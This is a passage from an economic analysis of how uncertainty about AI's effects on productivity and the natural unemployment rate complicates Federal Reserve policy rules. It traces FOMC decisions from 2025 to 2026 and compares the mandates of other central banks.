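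The output-gap version of the simple policy rule gives the gap a weight of 0.5, so an error of 1.2 points moves the prescribed rate by 0.6 points, more than two ordinary rate changes. That would do little harm if the error disappeared by the next quarter, but these errors last. From 2002 to 2014 every first estimate showed too much slack, by 1.5 points on average, enough to lower the prescribed rate by 0.75 points for twelve years. The errors then went the other way for five years. From 2021 the first estimates again showed slack when output was above potential, just as inflation was taking off. (Today's estimates could be wrong too, and economists may yet revise them.)

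Economists usually estimate potential output by fitting a smooth trend to the data, and the trend is hardest to estimate for the latest quarter because there are no later data yet. The other benchmarks have the same problem, and later data only partly solve it. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, collected estimates of the natural unemployment rate for 1970 that economists had made with decades of later data. The estimates ranged from 4.2 to 6.5 percent. Actual unemployment that year was about 5 percent, so even thirty years later economists still disagreed about whether the labour market had been tight or slack.

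AI makes the estimates less reliable if it changes how fast potential output grows. Statistical methods eventually catch up with a one-time gain in capacity, but they can lag behind a change in the growth rate for years. The estimates' margins of error are little help because they assume that the structure of the economy stays the same.

### What went wrong in the 1970s

At the end of the 1960s, leading US policymakers thought the economy could sustain 4 percent unemployment. Later estimates put the natural rate at nearly 6 percent. The Federal Reserve kept trying to remove slack that did not exist, and inflation rose.

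Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, argued that this mistake was the main cause of the decade's high inflation. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), he showed that the Taylor rule would have prescribed interest rates close to the actual ones if officials had applied it to the output data published at the time. This finding challenged the common explanation that officials had been careless or unsystematic.

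Under the simple rule described earlier, underestimating u* leads to higher inflation. Suppose AI raises the true u* to 5.2 percent, but the FOMC goes on using 4.2. In the long run, unemployment settles at 5.2 percent and the policy rate at r* + π, so the rule's other two terms, 0.5(π − 2) and (u* − u), must cancel out. The unemployment term is 4.2 − 5.2 = −1, so 0.5(π − 2) must equal 1, and inflation settles at 4 percent. The error has the same effect as raising the inflation target from 2 to 4 percent. Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, calculated that under a rule that responds more strongly to unemployment, a one-point error is equivalent to raising the target by 3 points.

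*Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) notes that if the Taylor rule describes the policy of the 1970s, then the rule produced the Great Inflation. This is awkward for anyone who recommends it. Other possible explanations for that inflation are that officials confused real and nominal interest rates, or believed that they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Those mistakes could have occurred alongside the error about slack, and later revisions show that errors about slack continued after the 1970s.

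### Two opposite mistakes

AI could lead the FOMC to raise rates unnecessarily when supply has really grown, or to keep them too low when the gains are smaller than expected. Money and Banking describes both risks as serious, and the second is closer to what happened in the 1970s.

Suppose potential output starts growing by 3 percent a year, actual output keeps pace, and the FOMC still assumes potential growth of 2 percent. After two years it overestimates the output gap by 2 points, so the rule prescribes a rate that is 1 point too high. But faster growth also raises r*, by about 0.6 points if we use the ratio implied by Paulson's productivity scenarios. If the FOMC misses that as well, the errors partly offset each other and the prescribed rate is only 0.4 points too high. After four years it is 1.4 points too high, because the error in the output gap grows every year while the error in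 r* stays the same. So the FOMC can take a year or two to recognise a productivity boom without setting rates far too high, but not much longer.

A rise in u* is more dangerous, because nothing in the rule offsets it. Orphanides and Williams simulated an economy in which u* and r* both rise by 1.5 points over two and a half years, and the central bank recognises this only gradually. Under the classic Taylor rule, inflation peaks 3 points above target. Under a more elaborate rule, designed to be the best possible if the central bank knew the benchmarks exactly, inflation peaks almost 7 points above target and is still nearly 3 points above it after seven years. The elaborate rule does worse because it responds so strongly to the estimated unemployment gap, which in this case is mostly error.

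### Taking smaller steps

In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that a central bank unsure of how strongly its policy works should do less than it would if it were certain. Suppose inflation is g points too high, and each point on the policy rate lowers inflation by k points on average, with a standard deviation of s. A larger rate increase brings inflation closer to target on average, but it also makes the result less predictable. The increase that minimises the expected squared miss is

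x = (g / k) ÷ (1 + s² / k²)

Suppose inflation is 1 point too high. If the central bank is certain that a 1-point rate rise lowers inflation by 0.5 points (k = 0.5), it should raise its rate by 2 points. If 0.5 is an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.25 (s = 0.25), it should raise its rate by only 1.6 points.

Brainard's result calls for a smaller step only because of uncertainty about k, though people sometimes use it to justify doing little whenever the economy is confusing. Donovan's claim that AI investment barely responds to interest rates implies that k has fallen. If k were known to be 0.4, the right increase would be 2.5 points, larger than before. The formula also covers only a single decision, so it omits the danger that people will come to expect high inflation while the central bank moves slowly. Another objection is that a central bank with little room to cut should act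 fast, but Money and Banking points out that this doesn't apply when the policy rate is far above zero.

Similar reasoning applies to an uncertain estimate of the output gap. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 2 points and the error in a raw first estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best guess of the true gap is then 64 percent of the estimate, since 2² / (2² + 1.5²) = 0.64. If the estimate is 1 percent, the FOMC should act as if the gap were 0.64 percent. Orphanides and Williams show that it should respond even less if it is also unsure how large its errors usually are.

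How well a policy rule works depends heavily on how large the FOMC assumes those errors to be. Orphanides and Williams scored rules on how much inflation, unemployment and interest rates fluctuated, with lower scores being better. A Taylor rule designed for perfectly known benchmarks scored 1.54 when there were no errors, but 11.11 with errors of a realistic size. One designed for realistic errors scored 2.02 without errors and 2.56 with them. Allowing for errors that didn't exist therefore raised the score by about half a point, compared with more than eight points for ignoring errors that did.

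### Responding to changes instead of levels

Orphanides and Williams recommend a "difference rule", which leaves out the benchmarks altogether:

i = i₋₁ + a(π − 2) − b(u − u₋₁)

Here i₋₁ and u₋₁ are last quarter's policy rate and unemployment rate, and a and b are positive weights. Under this rule, the central bank raises its rate when inflation is above target and lowers it when unemployment is rising. If the rate is still too low, inflation stays high and the central bank raises the rate again, so it can find the right level without first estimating r* or u*.

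How well the difference rule works depends on how people form their expectations. The table compares it with the more elaborate rule designed for known benchmarks, scoring both on the same scale in three models of the economy.

| How people form expectations | Elaborate rule, benchmarks known | Elaborate rule, realistic errors | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly by looking ahead (main model) | 1.23 | 4.71 | 1.46 |
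| By looking ahead | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mostly from past experience | 2.19 | 2.53 | 5.13 |

The difference rule does well in the first two models because people expect the central bank to keep raising its rate until inflation falls, and plan accordingly. It performs badly when people mostly extrapolate from the past, because the policy rate has risen too high by the time inflation returns to target. This weakness is a concern in 2026 because people could begin to treat above-target inflation as normal.

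In a September 2025 speech, Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued that uncertainty about r* is not a reason to leave it out of policy, since officials use potential growth and the natural unemployment rate, which are also uncertain. The results for the third model give his argument some support, because ignoring the benchmarks entirely leads to poor outcomes in that model. But even there, Orphanides and Williams found that a central bank should respond much less to uncertain benchmarks than to known ones. A reasonable compromise is to keep all three benchmarks but give each less weight.

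Orphanides (2024), in *Enhancing resilience with natural growth targeting*, proposes a version based on total spending:

i = i₋₁ + 0.5(n − n*)

In this rule, n is forecast growth in nominal GDP (output valued at current prices) over about a year. The benchmark n* is 2 percent inflation plus the growth rate of potential output. Using forecasts available at the time, he found that policy had stayed fairly close to the rule since the early 1990s, except after the pandemic. In 2021 the policy rate averaged 1.6 percentage points below the rule's prescription and was more than a point below it in every quarter. Following the rule would have meant raising rates sooner, although low rates were only part of the reason for the inflation that followed.

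A version of the rule that uses inflation and unemployment instead of spending gives a rough estimate for December 2026. With core inflation at 3.3 percent and unemployment steady, it prescribes raising the interest rate over the quarter by 0.65 percentage points, half the gap between inflation and the 2 percent target. That would take the rate from the middle of the current range to about 4.5 percent. If nothing changed, the rule would prescribe the same increase the next quarter. But Orphanides prefers forecasts to past data. If forecasters expected core inflation of 2.6 percent, the increase would be 0.3 points, close to the usual quarter-point move.

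The spending version still requires an estimate of potential growth, and AI could make that estimate wrong. Suppose potential output grows by 3 percent, the FOMC assumes 2, and inflation is at its 2 percent target. Nominal GDP then grows by 5 percent, as it should, but the FOMC has set n* at 4. The rule raises the policy rate by half a point each quarter, or 2 points in a year if spending does not slow. The ordinary output-gap rule would set the rate only half a point too high after the first year.

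The difference rule compares more favourably over a longer period. Under it, the FOMC stops raising rates once spending growth has slowed to 4 percent, which leaves inflation at 1 percent instead of 2. Under the output-gap rule, the error keeps growing as long as the FOMC misjudges the trend, and inflation falls further below target each year. According to Orphanides, errors about potential growth have also historically been about a tenth as large as errors about the output gap. But a lasting AI boom could make errors about potential growth larger than usual.

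Using unemployment instead of spending avoids that problem, but it could lead the FOMC to respond to structural unemployment with low rates, at least until inflation rose. If AI displaced enough workers to raise both the natural unemployment rate (u*) and actual unemployment by one percentage point within a year, the Federal Reserve's version of the difference rule would prescribe a one-point cut at the end of that year, before counting any response to inflation. It would therefore be sensible to calculate both versions, because very different answers would give the FOMC reason to suspect that productivity or u* had changed.

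### Planning for more than one future

Every policy rule still requires a judgment about where the economy is heading, so Money and Banking recommends that the FOMC prepare for several paths instead of relying on one forecast. Suppose the FOMC thinks the right policy rate a year from now is equally likely to be 3.5 percent, because AI has expanded supply, or 5 percent, because the gains have disappointed. A rate of 4.25 percent would be wrong by 0.75 points either way. Choosing 3.5 or 5 percent would be right half the time and wrong by 1.5 points the other half. If the harm grows with the square of the error, either of those choices does twice as much harm on average as 4.25 percent. With inflation already too high, the FOMC might reasonably choose a rate somewhat above 4.25 percent.

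The compromise makes sense only while the FOMC can't tell the two futures apart. Money and Banking argues that once the evidence is clear, the committee should move quickly and decisively, and that it should announce this intention in advance. Otherwise, a large move could alarm investors who had come to expect small ones. The Federal Reserve showed that it can act fast in 2022, when, after waiting too long, it raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points at four meetings in a row.

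Evidence rarely becomes clear all at once, so a committee used to small steps may always find a reason to wait for one more report. Waiting would be harder to justify if the committee had said beforehand what evidence it would treat as decisive.

### What economists expect from AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to describe the possible paths. It reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and the experts received $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

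Respondents forecast the economy under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
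- Rapid progress: AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The last figure may already be out of date, because a separate panel of experts gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026.

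| Economists' median forecast for 2030, percent | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Workers' share of income | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| Share of work hours assisted by AI | 8 | 13 | 24 |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

The economists' forecasts for 2030 are fairly ordinary even in the rapid scenario, in which machines outperform people at most tasks. They expected firms to take years to adopt AI, as firms did with electricity and computers, and mentioned shortages of power and chips. The scenarios differ more by 2050, when forecast labour force participation is 55 percent after rapid progress and about 59 percent after slow progress. Karger and colleagues say that some forecasters may have stayed too close to the historical data,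 which the survey displayed prominently.

The median forecasts are also very uncertain. For GDP growth in 2030, the combined forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points if AI progress is slow or moderate and 2 points if it is rapid. The FOMC's benchmarks would therefore be least reliable if progress is rapid, which is when AI would matter most.

The economists disagree about growth mainly because they hold different views of AI's economic effects, and hardly at all because they hold different views of its capabilities. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a probability of between 7 and 20 percent. Rapid progress adds only about one point to expected growth, so that difference changes a forecast by a little over 0.1 points. Even raising the probability from 14 to 50 percent would add only about 0.35 points, if the medians are treated as averages. But when all the economists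 assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, rather than from disagreement between economists about AI or economics. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI, because each scenario combines software with robotics and two people could imagine quite different versions of the "rapid" scenario. Still, most respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions assumed faster progress in software than in robots.

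### Evidence that could tell the paths apart

Since the unemployment forecasts hardly differ between the scenarios, Money and Banking suggests several other measures:

| Indicator | What would point to large gains from AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI | A share near 24 percent by 2030, compared with 8 | Measures use, whether or not it saves money |
| AI's share of electricity | About 7 percent by 2030, compared with 2 | Rises with data-centre spending even if customers don't come |
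| Costs per unit where firms use AI most | Falling relative to other industries | Energy prices and tariffs also affect costs |
| Prices and quantities of the same product | Prices fall while sales rise | Nobody regularly publishes the two together |
| Hiring in exposed occupations and AI-intensive firms | Weak hiring while output grows | A slump can look similar until output data arrive |
| Changes in tasks within jobs | Workers move to tasks that AI can't do | Occupation statistics don't record them |

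(Worker flows, discussed earlier, would help to separate structural from cyclical unemployment.)

Costs and prices are probably more useful for setting interest rates than the first two indicators, because they help the FOMC distinguish a gain in supply from a rise in demand. The first two indicators vary most clearly between the scenarios, but they measure how much people use AI, and the survey suggests that knowing this would leave most of the economic uncertainty unresolved.

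Much of the necessary data already exists in separate places. The Census Bureau asks 1.2 million businesses about AI every two weeks, but nobody can link a firm's answers to its prices, staff and output. Money and Banking makes three proposals to the Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs. The Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis would work together to make that link. The St. Louis Fed would regularly measure AI-assisted work hours. The FOMC would name in advance the evidence most likely to change its mind and report on it regularly.

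The simplest proposal needs no new data. Whenever the Federal Reserve published an estimate of y*, u* or r*, it would also publish how far off earlier estimates had been and how often they had the wrong sign. For example, an estimated output gap of 0.5 percent would appear beside an average past revision of 1.2 points, so readers could see that the economy might have slack.

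## How AI entered the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2025 and 2026

The FOMC gets its estimates of spare capacity from the Federal Reserve's staff, who prepare a forecast for each of its eight regular meetings a year. By June 2026 the staff considered AI one of the causes of high inflation, and by late October almost every official at the meetings expected further rate increases.

### From the forecast to the vote

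Nineteen officials take part in the FOMC's discussions: the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. Only twelve of them vote: the governors, the president of the New York Fed and, in rotation, four of the other presidents.

At the Federal Reserve's two-day meeting in June 2026, the manager of market operations spoke first, about asset prices and investors' expectations, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026* (2026). The staff then reviewed the data on prices, jobs, output and credit, and presented their forecast and the main risks to it. They considered the forecast unusually uncertain, partly because of AI investment and adoption and the conflict in the Middle East. The staff also prepare alternative scenarios, in which they change an assumption, such as the rate of productivity growth, and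 calculate the effect on inflation and unemployment.

Four times a year, participants submit their own projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate. Each assumes the interest rates he or she considers appropriate, so the projections are not a joint plan. The published figures don't distinguish between an official who projects a low rate because she expects AI to raise productivity and one who projects the same rate because he expects the AI boom to collapse.

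Participants then discuss the economy and the policy rate. The twelve voters decide on an instruction to the New York Fed, which keeps the market rate within the chosen range, and on a short public statement.

The minutes generally appear three weeks later and describe the economy only as the committee knew it at the time, according to the release that accompanied the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, January 27–28, 2026* (2026). They indicate how many participants held a view with words such as "a few", "several", "many" and "most", and they name individuals only in the record of the vote. A reader can learn that several participants thought AI was raising prices across the economy, but not whether any of them had a vote. (Full transcripts come out after about five years.)

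### Jobs and tariffs in 2025

The table lists the main decisions between September 2025 and October 2026. The FOMC also met twice in the spring of 2026 and left the rate unchanged.

| Meeting | Policy rate afterwards, percent | Vote | What the dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 to 4.25 | 11–1 | Miran: a larger cut |
| October 2025 | 3.75 to 4 | 10–2 | Miran: a larger cut; Schmid: no change |
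| December 2025 | 3.5 to 3.75 | 9–3 | Miran: a larger cut; Goolsbee and Schmid: no change |
| January 2026 | 3.5 to 3.75 | 10–2 | Miran and Waller: a cut |
| June 2026 | 3.5 to 3.75 | 12–0 | |
| July 2026 | 3.5 to 3.75 | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan: an increase |
| September 2026 | 3.75 to 4 | 12–0 | |
| October 2026 | 3.75 to 4 | 10–2 | Cook and Hammack: an increase |

The FOMC cut its rate three times in late 2025, mainly because it was worried about jobs. Unemployment averaged 4.4 percent in the second half of that year. In October the committee judged that risks to employment justified another cut even though inflation had risen, according to *Federal Reserve Judged That Downside Risks to Employment Warranted an Additional Interest Rate Cut*, a bulletin from the National Association of Manufacturers.

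Officials' disagreements about inflation were mostly about tariffs. In September 2025 most officials expected the effects of that year's tariff increases to be felt by the end of 2026, and they mentioned productivity only as something that might ease inflation, according to The Fly's *FOMC majority emphasized upside risks to inflation outlooks, minutes show*. In October several participants thought inflation would be close to target without the tariffs, but many others doubted this because inflation had been too high for some time and showed little sign of returning to 2 percent, according to a summary by CME Group, which runs futures exchanges.

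Officials were more worried about the danger AI posed to financial markets. Connect Money's *Fed Officials See Solid Growth but Flag Inflation, AI Risks* (2026) reports that in January they were wary that AI-driven investment could threaten financial stability. The FOMC kept its rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent that month, and the two dissenters, Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller, wanted another cut.

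### Warsh's first meetings

Energy prices rose after the conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz. When Warsh chaired his first meeting, on 16 and 17 June, the staff estimated that PCE inflation had reached 4.1 percent in May, with core inflation at 3.4 percent. Unemployment was 4.3 percent. The staff attributed the rise in inflation over the previous year to tariffs, energy and input costs, and the surge in demand from the AI buildout. They raised their inflation forecast for 2026 and 2027, partly because of AI's effect on consumer prices.

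Many participants expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of electricity and technology products. Most thought the economy risked growing faster than its potential, partly because of AI investment, and that this could make inflation more persistent. Only "some" mentioned that AI would lower costs and add to supply, and they expected this to take time. "Many", "most" and "some" are a rough guide to opinion, because participants who didn't mention productivity gains may still have expected them. But concern about AI's effect on demand was evidently more common than confidence that it would soon add to supply.

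Most participants could imagine price pressures fading, and nearly all of them said they would then hold or eventually lower the rate. Most could also imagine AI demand, the conflict or tariffs keeping inflation high, and nearly all said they would then raise it. They disagreed about which scenario was more likely. Many expected the right year-end rate to be within or slightly below the current range, while many others expected it to be higher. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) describes one group that saw continuing price pressure from the AI buildout and another that expected falling energy prices to lower inflation.

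The case for patience in June rested mainly on energy and tariffs, whose effects officials expected to wane, and much less on AI making the economy more productive. But productivity gains already in the data, whatever their cause, made the economy look less overheated. The staff expected productivity growth to stay strong and GDP to grow about as fast as potential output in 2026. If the staff had assumed that potential output was growing a percentage point more slowly, the same GDP growth would have added a point to the output gap within a year, and the output-gap version of the simple rule would have prescribed a rate half a point higher.

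All twelve voters agreed to leave the rate unchanged, although a few participants saw a case for raising it. The FOMC also dropped the suggestion in its statement that its next move would be a cut.

In July the Federal Reserve voted 9 to 3 against raising interest rates. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, who run the Federal Reserve Banks of Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas, voted for a quarter-point increase. Unemployment had fallen to 4.2 percent, and the staff estimated June core inflation at 3.3 percent. According to the minutes, participants who favoured an increase thought price pressures were broad, and a few of them argued that acting now would help avoid a steeper series of increases later. The other participants generally wanted to see more data.

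At the same meeting, participants disagreed about whether AI was raising only some prices or inflation in general, and a few thought it was too early to know. The minutes don't connect this disagreement to the vote. Someone who saw a general rise in demand might naturally want a higher rate, but supporters of an increase could argue for one based on services and other prices, without mentioning AI.

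In July, AI gave the FOMC little reason to worry about employment. Several participants thought that uncertainty about AI was making firms reluctant both to hire and to fire. Several observed that the widespread layoffs people had feared had not happened. A few judged that AI had so far had little net effect on employment, because the AI buildout was creating jobs while AI displaced some workers elsewhere.

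### Why the FOMC raised its rate in September

By the September meeting, core inflation had not improved. The staff estimated it at 3.4 percent in August, or 3.2 percent under the revised method, and total inflation had edged up because of energy prices. Unemployment was down to 4.1 percent, and hiring had picked up in August. The staff now expected inflation to return to 2 percent in 2029, a year later than they had forecast in July. MarketWatch's *Fed's minutes show no appetite for a series of interest-rate hikes* (2026) reports that all nineteen officials supported raising the federal funds rate to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, the first increase since July 2023.

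Fed officials had different reasons for supporting a rate increase in September. According to Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026), many participants wanted to guard against stronger-than-expected demand or new supply shocks. Some wanted to stop higher energy costs from spreading to other prices. Others thought demand was already starting to drive inflation, which would call for a longer series of increases. A couple said they had raised their estimates of the neutral rate. AI may have influenced those estimates, but officials can also raise them for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

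Officials named AI, tariffs and energy as causes of inflation, but energy explains most of the recent swings. Total inflation fell from 4.1 percent in May to about 3.7 percent in June, then rose to 3.8 percent in August, while core inflation moved by only a tenth of a point. Tariffs and AI both raise the prices of goods in the core index. By the estimates described earlier, tariffs contributed 0.2 to 0.4 points and AI 0.4 to 0.45.

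Tariffs, energy and AI differed more clearly in their expected effects on future inflation. In July several participants thought firms had largely finished passing on the earlier tariff increases, and most expected energy's contribution to fade, while AI companies kept announcing larger investment plans. AI investment also adds to demand, which a higher policy rate can restrain, whereas a higher rate can't reopen a shipping lane or repeal a tariff. AI was therefore a stronger reason to raise rates than its share of inflation alone would suggest.

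Even without AI, the FOMC would probably have had grounds to raise its rate. With August's core inflation of 3.2 percent, unemployment at 4.1 percent and the June estimates of r* and u*, the simple rule prescribes 5 percent (1.1 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 0.1). Removing AI's 0.45 points from inflation lowers that to about 4.3 percent, still well above the 3.5 to 3.75 percent range the committee was leaving. This calculation removes only AI's direct effect on prices and ignores other effects, such as spending by shareholders whom the AI boom has made richer. But the order of events leads to a similar conclusion. In June most participants already thought that AI investment could prolong inflation, and they all voted to wait or accepted waiting. By September another summer had passed without a fall in core inflation.

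The vote is also the best evidence of how much weight officials gave to AI's future benefits. Warsh, the committee's best-known believer in those benefits, supported the increase, and nobody dissented on the ground that productivity gains would soon bring inflation down. Hopes for such gains may still have made some officials content with a small increase. Most officials expected to raise the rate only once more, then hold it until 2028, when they would begin lowering it slowly.

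### The October hold

On 28 October the FOMC voted 10 to 2 to leave its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. The economy had strengthened since September. Warsh said at the press conference that consumer spending had probably grown by more than 3 percent in the third quarter and business investment at about a double-digit pace, led by high-tech investment. The unemployment rate had changed little. The Labor Department's consumer price index, which differs from the PCE index that the FOMC targets, had risen 3.7 percent in the year to September.

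The FOMC's statement, reprinted in Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), described productivity growth as strong but inflation as elevated. The committee said it needed more information to decide what policy would bring inflation back to 2 percent in time.

Hammack dissented again, and so did Lisa Cook. Both wanted a quarter-point increase. Cook's vote surprised observers, who had expected Logan and Kashkari to join Hammack, according to Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*. It was consistent with Cook's earlier argument that AI investment was adding to demand and might have raised the neutral rate, although a vote doesn't reveal which of several arguments persuaded her. (President Trump has tried to dismiss Cook, and the Supreme Court ruled in June that she could keep her seat while the case continues.)

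The minutes, published on 18 November, showed that the committee was closer to raising its rate than the vote implied. Most participants supported waiting, many because they wanted to learn more about AI investment and other matters, but a few called it a close decision. Some favoured an immediate increase. The journalist Nick Timiraos, cited by 华尔街见闻, pointed out that this group may have included more than the two dissenters, because officials without a vote could also belong to it. A few supporters of an increase were willing to wait as long as the committee made clear that it might tighten further.

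Almost all participants thought further increases would probably be appropriate in the coming months. Lichtenberg reports that the vast majority said high energy prices were still adding to inflation, while "many" mentioned AI's effect on technology prices. Many also considered the AI buildout an important risk to inflation. Some of them said the surge in investment could raise demand further above supply if new capacity came more slowly than planned.

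Some officials thought that productivity gains from AI would raise output without making workers scarcer, according to Xinhua, while others worried that firms were overinvesting, would earn less than they hoped and were crowding out other investment. Almost all of the nineteen officials expected higher rates, so at least some of those who expected AI to raise output must have been among them. They evidently thought that raising rates before the gains arrived was consistent with expecting those gains.

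Rugaber reports that the vast majority of officials worried inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and the AI buildout faded.

### The debate before the December meeting

By mid-November officials were arguing mainly about how far and how fast to raise the rate. Waller, who had voted for a cut in January, now wanted the FOMC to consider a half-point increase in December, twice the usual size. He said on 18 November that core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent over the previous three months. Firms increasingly believed that customers would accept price increases of about 3 percent, and he wanted to break that belief before it spread.

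Waller's second reason concerned Warsh's reluctance to discuss future decisions. If investors expect a quarter-point increase in December and another in January, longer-term rates rise in advance and help to restrain spending. Without guidance from the chairman, Waller argued, investors can't tell whether a second increase will follow, so the FOMC has to do more at once. Warsh thinks such guidance would tie the committee to a path it might later regret. AI makes forecasts less reliable, which supports Warsh's case against making promises, but it also strengthens Waller's argument, because companies planning data centres years ahead would respond more to a rate increase if they expected it to last.

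John Williams, president of the New York Fed, saw no need for "dramatic action". Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed, who has no vote this year, expected the economy to need several rate increases before the spring of 2027. Mary Daly of San Francisco leaned towards further increases because, like Waller, she worried that companies had become more willing to pass on their costs. On 18 November traders saw a 96 percent chance of a quarter-point increase in December and a 4 percent chance of a half-point increase.

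Outside the Federal Reserve, opinions ranged more widely. Analysts at Bank of America thought the FOMC was falling behind inflation. Luke Tilley, chief economist of Wilmington Trust, had told MarketWatch in October that the rate increases were over and that the Federal Reserve would have to cut in 2027. Wage growth was weak, and he saw no inflation coming from consumers. His argument is somewhat convincing against the idea of general excess demand but less so about AI, because companies can bid up the prices of memory chips and electricity while households spend cautiously.

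The November elections added another uncertainty. David Rosenberg, who runs an economic research firm, asked how the FOMC would take into account the way new local limits on data centres affect growth. If the limits slow construction, they will reduce demand for builders and equipment in 2027, which weakens the case for higher rates, and delay the computing capacity that AI's productivity gains may require.

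These comments all came before the report that employers cut jobs in November. That report makes a half-point increase harder to justify, but core inflation was still 3.3 percent in October and unemployment was only 4 percent in November. Participants are due to submit new projections at the meeting on 8 and 9 December. If they raise their estimates of the longer-run policy rate again, as they did in September, some may be concluding that AI has lifted the neutral rate.

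### The Productivity and Jobs Task Force

Warsh told the FOMC in June that he planned five task forces on the conduct of monetary policy. He asked the one on productivity and jobs to study how fast and widely AI and other general-purpose technologies are spreading, how they affect the economy, and what that means for the Federal Reserve's inflation and employment goals. Its findings are meant "to inform the Federal Reserve's policy judgments", according to the Federal Reserve's page on the group.

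As noted earlier, its leaders, Marc Andreessen, Charles Jones and Asha Sharma, all have ties to companies with an interest in AI, and the economist Ethan Harris called the people Warsh had chosen "true believers". (Sharma's job at Microsoft is running the Xbox games business.)

Company leaders who expect a lot from AI may overestimate how much the economy can produce. If the FOMC adopted estimates that were too high, it would set its rate too low, as it did in the 1970s. These leaders' companies would also gain from lower rates, which make borrowing cheaper and tend to raise share prices. A committee that is raising rates partly because of AI investment therefore has reason to be careful about taking advice from the people making that investment.

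On the other hand, people in the industry can see how customers use AI and what it costs to run, often long before statisticians can. That knowledge is valuable but incomplete, since economists disagree more about AI's economic effects than about its capabilities. To find out whether AI will lower prices, the task force would also need evidence from the firms that use it.

Warsh has kept the task force separate from current rate decisions, saying in August that its recommendations would have "no bearing" on them. The minutes of the July meeting are consistent with this. Participants discussed AI at length without mentioning the group, although most expected the findings of another task force, on the Federal Reserve's securities holdings, to be useful in later discussions.

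The separation has to be temporary, because an estimate of how much AI adds to potential output is useful to the FOMC only if it eventually affects rate decisions. Warsh has promised that such an estimate won't affect decisions before the task force has finished, but his promise doesn't cover how the FOMC will check the estimate afterwards.

The task force held a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November, which Warsh opened on what he called his first visit to a Reserve Bank as chairman. Two of the three futures he described in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026) were unwelcome. This partly answers the complaint about true believers, but Warsh was speaking for himself, and the task force's leaders may weigh those possibilities differently.

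From 2027, the FOMC will devote one of its eight yearly meetings entirely to strategy, with no vote on the policy rate, and Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028. Officials could use these meetings to question the task force's estimates without also having to decide whether to raise rates.

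## Central banks with other mandates

Unlike the FOMC, many central banks have to put stable prices first, which might leave them less free to respond if AI puts people out of work. However, Schnabel (2026), speaking in March as a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, argued in *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* that a dual mandate "rarely leads to fundamentally different policy prescriptions". AI is a hard test of this claim because it can raise prices and unemployment at the same time.

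### Three mandates

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets one policy rate for the whole euro area. Under the EU treaties, its primary objective is price stability, which it defines as 2 percent inflation over the medium term. It may support the EU's other aims, including full employment, only "without prejudice to the objective of price stability".

The Bank of England also ranks price stability above its other goals. According to its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), its Monetary Policy Committee must keep inflation low and stable and, "subject to maintaining price stability", support the government's economic policy. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2 percent. After a shock, the committee need not return inflation to target immediately if doing so would cause undesirable volatility, so it can prevent some job losses even though it has no employment goal.

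The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) pursues price stability alongside "the maintenance of full employment". It aims for inflation between 2 and 3 percent and defines full employment as the most employment the economy can sustain while inflation stays low and stable. Sarah Hunter, an RBA assistant governor, discussed how the two goals are linked in a February 2026 speech, *Defining Full Employment and Its Intertwined Relationship with Inflation*. Under the RBA's definition, if AI raised the natural rate of unemployment, the bank would have no duty to restore the old level of employment.

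### Countries that import the AI boom

The three banks also face different versions of the AI shock. When a German company buys servers from Taiwan, the purchase adds almost nothing to German output, but the company still pays the higher price. For a country that imports its AI equipment, the boom therefore looks more like a supply shock than a demand shock.

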